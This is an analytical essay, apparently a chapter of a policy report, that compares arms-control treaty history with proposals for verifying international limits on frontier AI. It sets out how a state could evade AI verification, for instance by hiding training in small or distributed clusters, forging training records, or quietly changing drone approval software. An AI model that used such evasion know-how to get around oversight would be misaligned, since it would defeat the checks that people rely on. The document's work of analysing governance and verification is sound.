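SALT I froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years from 1972. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The Soviet Union also got a higher ceiling for missiles on submarines, but the United States had more bombers and a lead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides added thousands during the 1970s without breaking it.

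Governments sometimes gave up weapons to stay within arms limits. The US Senate never approved SALT II, and Ronald Reagan had called it "fatally flawed" before he became president. Yet in 1985 he decided to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a SALT limit. He abandoned the limits the following year. Giving up one old submarine was a small sacrifice, but it is evidence that an agreement changed the behavior of a government that opposed it.

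The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each for shooting down missiles, and a later protocol reduced this to one site with 100 interceptors. The idea was that a state confident that it could retaliate would have less reason to build more missiles. Satellites could see the large radars that such defences needed, which is how the United States found the Soviet one at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty lasted 30 years, and its end shows that governments can also abandon limits because they feel strong enough to do without them. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing threats from terrorists and "rogue states". The United States was then far stronger than Russia, so it left with little fear of its old rival.

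The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States. It had not accepted similarly unequal cuts when relations were worse, so the treaty is better evidence of what rivals can do when tension is falling than when it is rising.

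The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. Russia first fired it over a forbidden range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain missiles not intended for use on land. It then fired the missile over a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful alone, but together they produced a missile that could fly a forbidden range from a mobile launcher.

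The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In 2019 the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice. It also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles. Five years of accusations had not brought Russia back into compliance, even though the United States by then had strong evidence and the support of its NATO allies.

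### New START and the year after it

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries stopped on-site inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors to nuclear sites during the confrontation over Ukraine. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this reaction.

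Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, but both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Experts put each side's deployed warheads at about 1,700. That estimate does not show cheating, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. His officials wanted a new agreement that included China and covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, while Russia wanted Britain and France included. China's arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads but was still much smaller than the American or Russian arsenal, and China refused to join.

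The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks as soon as possible. In late September, its spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

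China showed small signs of being more open to talks. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him.

The expiry looks more like the bargaining problem that Fearon described than a case of cheating. Both governments said they were keeping the limits, but they let them lapse because they could not agree on which other countries to include. Each must now rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other is adding warheads, and satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

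### The landmine convention on Russia's border

The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines forbids its members to use, make or stockpile these weapons "under any circumstances". UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* requires members to report annually to the UN Secretary-General and lets them vote to send up to nine experts to investigate a suspected violation. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Russia, the United States and China never joined.

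In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the convention banning anti-personnel mines. In *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025), they wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The Baltic withdrawals took effect at the end of 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 (Dzheripa, 2026, *Finland finally withdraws from the convention banning anti-personnel mines*), and Poland's on 20 February.

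These were the first withdrawals since the convention took effect in 1999. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland had finished destroying its old stockpile in 2016. Poland's deputy defence minister said in The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* that the country would lay the new mines only if there was a realistic threat of Russian aggression.

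UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* quotes a Polish lawmaker who defended the withdrawal by saying that Ukraine had delayed the Russian invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. If the claim is true, Ukraine was breaking the convention at the time.

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Convention during the war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending it. The other members decided that the convention does not allow suspension (Norwegian People's Aid, *States Parties Affirm*). Ukraine has since made and used mines anyway, including some it drops from drones.

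The five withdrawals strongly support the weak form of the sceptical claim. Governments that had kept the rule for years left when they thought it endangered them, and the other 162 members could only protest. But Russia was outside the convention, so its neighbours were giving up a weapon that their likely enemy kept. In the earlier game, a state in that position received a payoff of 0. The withdrawals are therefore little evidence of whether the same governments would have left a convention that Russia was also keeping.

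Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the Ottawa Convention, according to The Straits Times' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). Its border with Russia is short and far to the north, so mines may be less useful there. Lebanon joined the convention during its own conflict.

### Nuclear weapons and the forecasts of their spread

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors check the nuclear material that those other members declare. In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15 to 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Besides the five the treaty recognises, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, the only member to have left.

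Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline for measuring the treaty's effect. He was describing only a possibility, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was defending talks on a nuclear test ban. Many countries able to build a bomb also had reasons besides the treaty not to. Some relied on American protection, and others decided the cost was too high.

South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme even though it faced a serious threat. It started the programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to withdraw its support, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gradually gave up the work. American pressure seems to have mattered more than the treaty, though the treaty set a standard that the United States could demand and provided inspectors to check compliance. Rivals such as the United States and China have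 no common protector that could press them in the same way over AI.

### How the limits failed

The cases look different when secret cheating is separated from lawful exit and from collapse in war.

| Limit | Secret cheating | Lawful exit or expiry | Collapse in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | Not the main problem | None | Germany released chlorine in 1915, and others followed |
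| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Not the main problem | None | Germany dropped them in 1939–40, the United States in 1941 |
| Washington and London naval limits | Overweight cruisers | Japan gave notice in 1934 | None; the main limits lapsed before the war |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Not the main problem | None | Largely held in Europe, but not in Ethiopia or China |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Large Soviet programme | None | None |
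| SALT limits | Disputed violations | United States abandoned them in 1986 | None |
| ABM Treaty | Radar at Krasnoyarsk | United States left in 2002 | None |
| INF Treaty | Russian cruise missile, by the American account | United States left in 2019 | None |
| New START | Unproven accusations | Expired in 2026, after Russia's open suspension in 2023 | None |
| Landmine convention | Not the main problem | Five states left in 2025–26 | Ukraine made and used mines |
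| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iraq, Libya and North Korea | North Korea left in 2003 | None |

Secret cheating did the most damage to limits on biological weapons, where outsiders could see the least. In the other cases, governments more often withdrew openly or broke a rule where the enemy could see it. Better inspection would not have kept Japan in the naval treaties or Finland in the landmine convention.

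A state that withdraws openly at least warns the other parties. Japan's notice gave them two years, while the ABM, INF and landmine treaties required six months. Two years' warning was useful because battleships take years to build. Six months' notice would be less useful to a state worried about frontier AI, since Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at only about seven months.

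### What compliance proves

Counting the treaties that states kept is a bad way to settle the argument, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996). They judged a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties need little enforcement, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that governments rarely sign deep ones.

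The repeated game can show how this works. Let *D* be the depth of a limit, and keep the payoff of a mutual race at 1 a year. Suppose that mutual restraint brings 1 + 2*D* a year, and that cheating brings an extra 2*D*² in the year it happens. When *D* is 1, these are the earlier payoffs of 3 for restraint and 5 for cheating. If everyone detects and punishes cheating after a year, a government will keep the limit when

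*w* ≥ *D*/(1 + *D*),

where *w* is again the weight it gives to next year's payoff. A government with a *w* of 0.4 will keep any limit with a depth of up to about 0.67 and break deeper ones. If governments know this about each other, they will sign only the shallower agreements. A historian would then find perfect compliance, but it would say nothing about a limit with a depth of 1.

Downs and his colleagues were criticising, among others, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose article "On Compliance" appeared in 1993. Chayes and Chayes had argued that states normally intend to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, negotiation changes what governments think is in their interest, and officials then follow the rules routinely because reconsidering every decision would take too much effort. They thought violations were more often due to vague wording, a lack of means or slow adjustment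 than to deliberate cheating. They therefore recommended clarifying the rules, helping states meet them and pressing violators to explain themselves, since governments seldom impose sanctions.

SALT partly supports this reply. The two governments set up a joint commission that dealt with several complaints in the 1970s, including one that American shelters over missile silos hid them from Soviet satellites. But explaining the rules better would not have ended the Soviet germ weapons programme, because it did not arise from a misunderstanding. Chayes and Chayes describe routine compliance well, but Downs and his colleagues are more useful for judging an AI limit that would require real sacrifice.

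The record can also make treaties look less effective than they were, because it may not show the races they prevented. Before the ABM Treaty, the United States had planned a missile-defence system with 12 sites. It completed one, in 1975, and Congress closed it within months. The treaty may have prevented an expensive race between missiles and defences, or the defences may have worked so poorly that both governments would have given up anyway. The best evidence of a treaty's effect is what a government was already building when it signed. The unfinished battleship *Washington* is therefore much stronger evidence than a missile-defence system that existed mostly on paper.

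### Predicting which limits will hold

Sean Watts, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, identifies six factors that affect whether states will limit a weapon. He thinks weapons are harder to regulate if they are very effective, if armed forces have already deployed them widely, or if they cause wounds that military doctors can treat with existing methods, and easier to regulate if they are notorious among the public. The record for novel weapons is mixed, and powerful states often try to restrict socially or militarily disruptive ones but seldom succeed.

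Rebecca Crootof's eight factors concern complete bans. Four are whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, how useful it is militarily, and whether anything else could do the same job. The other four are whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether earlier treaties cover the weapon, how the public and campaigners react, and how many and which states join.

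Scharre and Lamberth combine these ideas into two tests. A limit is desirable to states when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and when each state wants to stop its enemies from using it. It is feasible when the line is clear, states can comply and check each other's compliance, and few of them need to agree. They consider military value the biggest influence on whether states want a limit, and note that many successful limits cover weapons of little military value.

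Gas in the Second World War satisfies most of these conditions. Armies could kill with explosives instead, the public hated gas, the rule was simple, and soldiers would notice a violation at once. Yet gas was useful. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat alone makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. In Ethiopia, mustard gas was just as horrible and banned by the same protocol, but Italy used it because Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind. This is a problem for any list based mainly on the weapon's own qualities, but Scharre and Lamberth can explain it because they also treat reciprocity as a key factor.

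Landmines are a fairer test, because the withdrawals happened after these scholars had developed their lists. In the 1990s, mines were notorious for killing civilians, the ban was clear, and many members did not expect to need them. The convention's main weakness was the one covered by Crootof's question about which states join, since Russia and other major military powers had not joined. After the invasion of Ukraine, mines became more valuable to Russia's neighbours. Someone using the lists could have correctly expected the ban to come under strain, but would have been less able to predict which governments would leave. An analyst might have explained Norway's decision to stay by saying that mines are worth less on its border, but such reasons are easy to find after the fact.

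Frontier AI does badly on several of these tests. It may be extremely valuable to armed forces, its harms are less visible than those of a gas attack, and companies and governments already use it widely. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that states might limit particular uses. But few states would need to cooperate, at least to limit the most capable models, because only two countries are close to the frontier. It is much less certain that those two could verify each other's compliance.

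## Whether limits on AI can be checked

In the 1920s, governments could keep track of each other's battleships because battleships looked different from cargo ships. A military AI system, however, may run on the same chips as a commercial one, and may even be the same model. Sceptics infer that violations of a limit on AI could not be detected. Whether they are right depends on what the limit covers, because training a frontier model takes a building full of machines, but running one may take a single server.

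### Why some weapons are easier to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe explained why inspection can be dangerous. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make inspection dangerous. They sorted 24 weapon technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military form from its civilian form. It depends on the technology's size and shape, on how states develop and deploy it, and on how quickly they can convert one form into the other. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. An inspector checking a widely used technology is likely to see other things worth knowing, so high integration worsens the transparency-security trade-off.

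Five of the technologies changed category over time and count twice, which makes 29 cases.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | 2 cases, with agreements in both (long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites) | 6 cases, with agreements in 3 (nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons) |
| **Wide use** | 16 cases, with limits in all, though in 3 of them victors imposed the limits on defeated states | 5 cases, with 1 agreement (the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors) |

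Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". It contains cyberweapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and modern biotechnology. An agreement on any of these would need close inspection, because outsiders can't tell from a distance what the technology is for, but close inspection would reveal too much else. In the other groups, at least one of these problems is mild. States can check warships from a distance, without entering the shipyard. A uranium plant needs close inspection, but inspectors learn little there about the army.

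Technologies that changed category are the best evidence for the theory. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still launched from large, well-known pads, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. This change is a third explanation for SALT I, besides better satellites and a more equal balance of forces.

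Limits on space weapons became harder to check as the technology developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspectors, because American officials thought they could recognise such weapons. During the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it, and so could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections revealing enough to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk". Relations between the two countries had also worsened by then, but the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, even though the same governments signed SALT II in June 1979.

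The statistical pattern is weaker evidence than the histories. There are only five cases, and one is motor vehicles, which governments had little reason to limit. The article also gives chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identical scores. For both, military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, military use is narrow, and civilian use is wide. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biological weapons in the dead zone. If chemical weapons belonged there too, the dead zone would include a treaty with intrusive inspections.

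Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that the signs of what an AI system is for are in its code, and that governments will refuse to show that code to a rival because armed forces and companies will use AI for so many purposes. AI would not have qualified for their data set, which excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors. They describe AI as an enabling technology of that kind. They note that including such technologies would appear to strengthen their case, because no agreement limits them, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. Their forecast for AI therefore rests more on their reasoning about detection and disclosure than on the historical record.

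### Counting chips instead of reading code

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can check the hardware even if they can't interpret the software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Hatz finds that several proposals treat these chips the way nuclear agreements treat uranium and plutonium.

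*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from RAND, an American research organisation, gives the most detailed account of how limits on AI could be checked. Its method is to check what a state's chips computed and whether the agreement allowed it, without trying to tell military models from civilian ones. An agreement might, for example, cap the computation used in training or require a safety test before wide release. The method also covers large-scale use of finished models, but not work that needs only a few chips.

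Inspectors would begin by counting chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could track new chips from the factory, because TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and only three companies make the special memory those processors need. China's own chip factories would have to accept inspectors too. Chips already sold would be harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It found the buildings for only 15%, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites.

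Owners would declare their data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors could check each building against its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and leave cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips.

Power meters and heat sensors would show how heavily a data centre's chips had been used. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which gives 900,000 chip-days of computing. If the owner declares a training run that should take 600,000 chip-days, but the meters show the chips were busy throughout, a third of the computing is undeclared. However, if the meters are accurate only to within 5%, the owner could hide 45,000 chip-days, equivalent to 500 chips running the whole time. Across a million chips, the same error could hide the use of 50,000 chips.

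Inspectors could use training records to check what the declared computing produced. Developers already save copies of a model at intervals during training. If they gave inspectors these copies, along with the data and code, the inspectors could pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the earlier copy, and check whether the result approximately matches the later one. Suppose a developer falsified five of 100 intervals. Inspectors who repeated 20 would have about a 68% chance of choosing at least one of the five, and would need to repeat 45 for a 95% chance. But a developer might be able to forge records that pass this test without doing the declared training, and Baker and colleagues say that inspectors need further tests to catch such forgeries. Spot checks also can't reveal a run that the owner left out of the records, so inspectors would need the meters as well.

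### The six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so the whole system would not fail if one layer did.

| Layer | What it could catch | What it could miss | Readiness in 2025 | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | False accounts of what a chip ran | Work on hacked chips, or on old ones without the features | Basic versions existed, but with many known flaws | Potentially the model, data and code, or only a pass or fail if the protections work |
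| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not match the declared work | Encrypted traffic, and traffic that the tap cannot reach | The strongest versions needed new hardware | The data that chips exchange, unless a sealed device analyses it |
| Power and heat sensors with re-computation | Large undeclared jobs and false training records | Jobs within the margin of error | Sensors looked simple to build, but the analysis was unsolved | Power use, plus models and data inside a jointly guarded computing centre |
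| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that many employees know about | Work by a small, loyal group | Could start with little preparation | Answers to agreed questions, and anything else an employee reveals |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Convincing lies | Could start with little preparation | Much the same as from whistleblowers |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites as well as false declarations | Whatever the other state conceals well | Already in use | Whatever spies can get, with no agreed limit |

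The technical layers were far from ready. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features. If the features in existing chips proved too weak, states might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing four million would cost $120 billion. Funders committed far less to research, granting $4.1 million in 2024 for devices to monitor AI chips and announcing another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related hardware.

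Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the chance of catching a violation depends heavily on whether they are. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, a cheat would escape less than 2% of the time. But whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on people who know about the violation, so a government that used a small, carefully chosen team might defeat all three. If the three human layers succeeded or failed together, and so did the three technical ones, the cheat would escape 25% of the time. Keeping the team small would be difficult at present, since OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. But AI systems that write code could reduce the number of people who need to know.

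The dead zone might return in the last column of the table, because a model's weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets and a rival who saw them could copy the model. Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded computing centre to prevent this. The inspecting state would supply the computers, and the inspected state would control what information left the building, which might be only the word "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a related method with Anthropic, using protected chips to test a model confidentially. If these methods worked between rivals, they would remove much of the danger in letting inspectors look, and that danger is half of Vaynman and Volpe's argument. But a pilot between a friendly government and a willing company is weak evidence that Chinese officials would trust the security of an American chip.

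A list of data centres would also show an enemy what to bomb. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases. But those bases held weapons that could survive an attack or deter one, and a data centre can do neither by itself.

### Hidden and scattered computing

Large data centres are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. It estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. A government that wanted to avoid the public grid could generate that much power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more. It could also build underground, but it would then need more builders and engineers, any of whom might reveal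 the project.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may fail to identify data centers below 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment no longer stands out. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and a site near that size could exceed this threshold. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them working at 40% of that speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 in 100 days.

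A violator could also divide the work among many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that if the rules cover only large clusters of chips, a developer can train on several small ones and report nothing. The strictest proposal it considers, by Scher and colleagues, would therefore set the limit at 16 H100s or their equivalent. That is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on tracking chips and on informants.

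Training across distant sites is slower because the computers have to exchange so much data, but the methods are improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. These models are small compared with R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and which has 671 billion parameters. The paper also cites a RAND calculation that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large model from 2022, by splitting it into 58 parts that each looked unimportant. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar discussed in the paper, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of computers in general. His argument would be decisive if ordinary computers became good enough to train frontier models together. According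 to the paper, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if scattered training keeps improving.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that scattered training produces, though skilled opponents might disguise that traffic. Baker and colleagues point out that scattering training also requires more accomplices.

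### Better algorithms and copied models

A fixed limit on computing becomes easier to evade each year, because developers learn to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models released since 2012, that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of given ability would fall by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A training run that needed a 200-megawatt site would fit below the 10-megawatt line about two years later.

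This is most damaging to an agreement that freezes AI at a fixed level, because the limit would stay the same while the cost of secretly exceeding it fell. An agreement that only supervised the largest training runs would be weakened less, because developers at a hidden site would be competing with those at legal sites with far more chips. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't permanently stop a particular ability from spreading, but they think it could give governments time to prepare defences against new abilities before others acquire them.

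Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking which part of verification would fail first as the required computing shrinks. They think inspectors could still monitor known sites and track new chips, but could no longer find hidden chips. They also point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. This favors starting early, since each year of untracked sales adds to what inspectors would have to find. But they leave out political obstacles, which might be the main reason nobody starts.

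Limits on who may possess a finished model are much harder to check. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 take up around 700 gigabytes, so they fit on a portable drive, and a single server with eight high-memory chips can run the model. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone can download them without breaking an agreement or buying a large cluster. Inspectors could prove that a state had not trained a new model since then, but they would have little chance of proving that it had no copy of R1 or of a stolen model. In principle, developers could encrypt a model so that only approved chips could run it, but they would have to do so before it leaked.

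These gaps are a problem for Ferguson's proposed limit on possessing models like Mythos, because the United States and China could check each other's large training runs more easily than they could recover a copied file.

### Checking that a person approves a strike

Checking limits on how AI is used requires evidence other than computing power, because a targeting system may need little of it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as those used to distinguish similar Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty. No instrument can yet measure whether an AI system will behave dangerously, and researchers who study the inner workings of models have no method that all experts would accept as proof.

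Suppose two states promise that a person will approve every strike an AI system proposes. This is a realistic example, because diplomats have discussed rules of this kind for autonomous weapons for years.

Before an operation, inspectors could read the army's orders, watch officers train and examine the software on a sample of machines. They could also record the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check for the same fingerprint on later visits. A match would show that those machines had the approved program on those days, but not that the army had no other version. This is a clear example of the dead zone, because a close examination of the program would also reveal how the army finds its targets, which it would be especially reluctant to let a rival know.

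An army is unlikely to let enemy inspectors into its command post during an operation, and from outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that a computer launched alone. A fast attack doesn't prove that computers acted without approval. The Pentagon's 2,000 targets in four days in Iran work out to about one every three minutes, but if 20 officers had shared the decisions, each would have had about 25 a day. A drone that kept choosing new targets after the other side had jammed its radio would be better evidence. But an observer would have to know that the targets were new and that an officer hadn't approved them before the signal was lost.

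Afterwards, inspectors could ask for the record of approvals. If the army had sent a digital fingerprint of that record to a committee every hour, it could not easily change the record later without being caught. The committee could also compare the number of strikes in the record with the damage in satellite photographs, and ask about any that were missing. If the record showed one officer approving 400 strikes in ten minutes, or one every second and a half, that would be good evidence that nobody had properly considered them. But a program could enter approvals at a believable pace under an officer's name, and the committee would have no way of knowing. The record would also show which targets the army had found and how quickly, so the government would probably refuse to release it until the war was over.

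An army that promised its drones would wait for human approval could break that promise by changing the software, which would leave little for others to see. An engineer could change the instruction from "wait for approval" to "proceed unless someone objects", send the change to every drone overnight and reverse it before the next inspection. The army would need no new weapons, factories or soldiers. Poland's return to landmines, by contrast, requires buying millions of them, which takes time and is visible to other governments.

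The two states could slow this down with a physical lock. Each weapon could have a separate circuit that would prevent it from firing without a code from a device held by an officer. Inspectors could examine a sample of the circuits without reading the targeting software, and an army would have to open up every weapon to remove them. But the army could connect the officer's device to a computer, so the lock would be better at preventing a sudden change than at proving that a person was deciding.

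Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour when states can't verify limits on the technology itself. They acknowledge the disadvantage that others can respond only after the damage is done. This approach works best when the victim can see that someone broke the rule. A state would notice an attack on its power stations, even if it had trouble proving who was responsible, but it would not notice that another state's command post had skipped a required approval.

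### How far the nuclear comparison helps

Some features of nuclear inspection carry over to AI training. Nuclear programs and AI training both depend on a scarce physical input, and both look peaceful until late in the process. Nuclear inspectors work from declarations, check samples and treat a refusal to cooperate as a bad sign, and AI inspectors could do the same. They would also need help from national intelligence agencies, which is how the IAEA has often learned of violations.

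Governments accept nuclear inspectors partly because nuclear technology is isolated. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that they feared for the rest of their defences. An AI data centre, by contrast, may serve banks, hospitals and the army. States could isolate AI in a similar way by moving large training runs into separate buildings, and the agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would put all AI chips into monitored sites. These changes would make inspection safer, but they would mean asking companies to reorganise much of their business around it.

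Fujimoto and Benz repeat three other differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. AI is digital, and progress can come from small laboratories. It also changes so fast that it may be quite different by the time negotiators finish a treaty. The point about small laboratories applies better to new algorithms than to training frontier models, which still needs enormous computing clusters. The point about speed is more serious, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at anything like that rate.

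Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz also argues that the boldness of the early plans for atomic energy has encouraged people to consider ambitious plans now. These are fair reasons to study the history, but they don't make an "IAEA for AI" any more likely to work.

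Espionage shows the limits of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. In a study that Hatz discusses, Toby Ord argues that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, would not keep the key ideas behind advanced AI secret for long. Soviet spies obtained information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium and did not test a weapon until four years after the United States. A spy who copied a finished AI model would have the product itself and would need only enough chips to run it.

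## How much time a state has to answer a violation

Finding a secret training run helps the other side only if that side can still respond. The sceptics' fourth premise is that states cannot detect a violation of a limit on AI or cannot answer it in time, and the second part could be true even if inspectors caught every violation. In 1989, when American officials were working out how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having a timely countermeasure as separate tasks (Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

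The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the point when a response can no longer restore the victim's position. Suppose inspectors need four months to find a hidden training run, the victim's government takes two months to accept the evidence, and its laboratories need one month to resume work. The response takes seven months, which is soon enough if the window is 12 months but too late if it is six. Faster inspection does not shorten the total if the government takes correspondingly longer to accept the evidence.

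The time a state has to answer a violation also depends on what the agreement limits. An army can abandon a limit on use overnight, but an enemy with similar weapons can respond in kind just as fast. A limit on development gives more warning because training takes months, but the response is also slower because the victim has to restart research that it stopped. A limit on possession may leave no time to respond before the violator gains the capability, because a state that copies a model's files gains it at the moment it breaks the rule.

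### Punishment after the fact

Nuclear deterrence does not require the victim to stop an attack in time, because it can retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this with a race to AGI. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth at least

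(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the prize must be worth 102 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10% chance. An arsenal that is likely to survive therefore deters an attack even if no one detects the preparations.

The paper argues that a race to AGI offers no such second strike. A state that reached AGI and kept control of it would dominate its rival in every domain, and if it lost control, the rival would be ruined too, so deterrence would have to work before the system was finished. This is the extreme case, and it assumes that AGI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation, which Fearon disputes. If Fearon is right, a state that discovers a breakout late is worse off but can still protect its own territory, so it has longer to respond.

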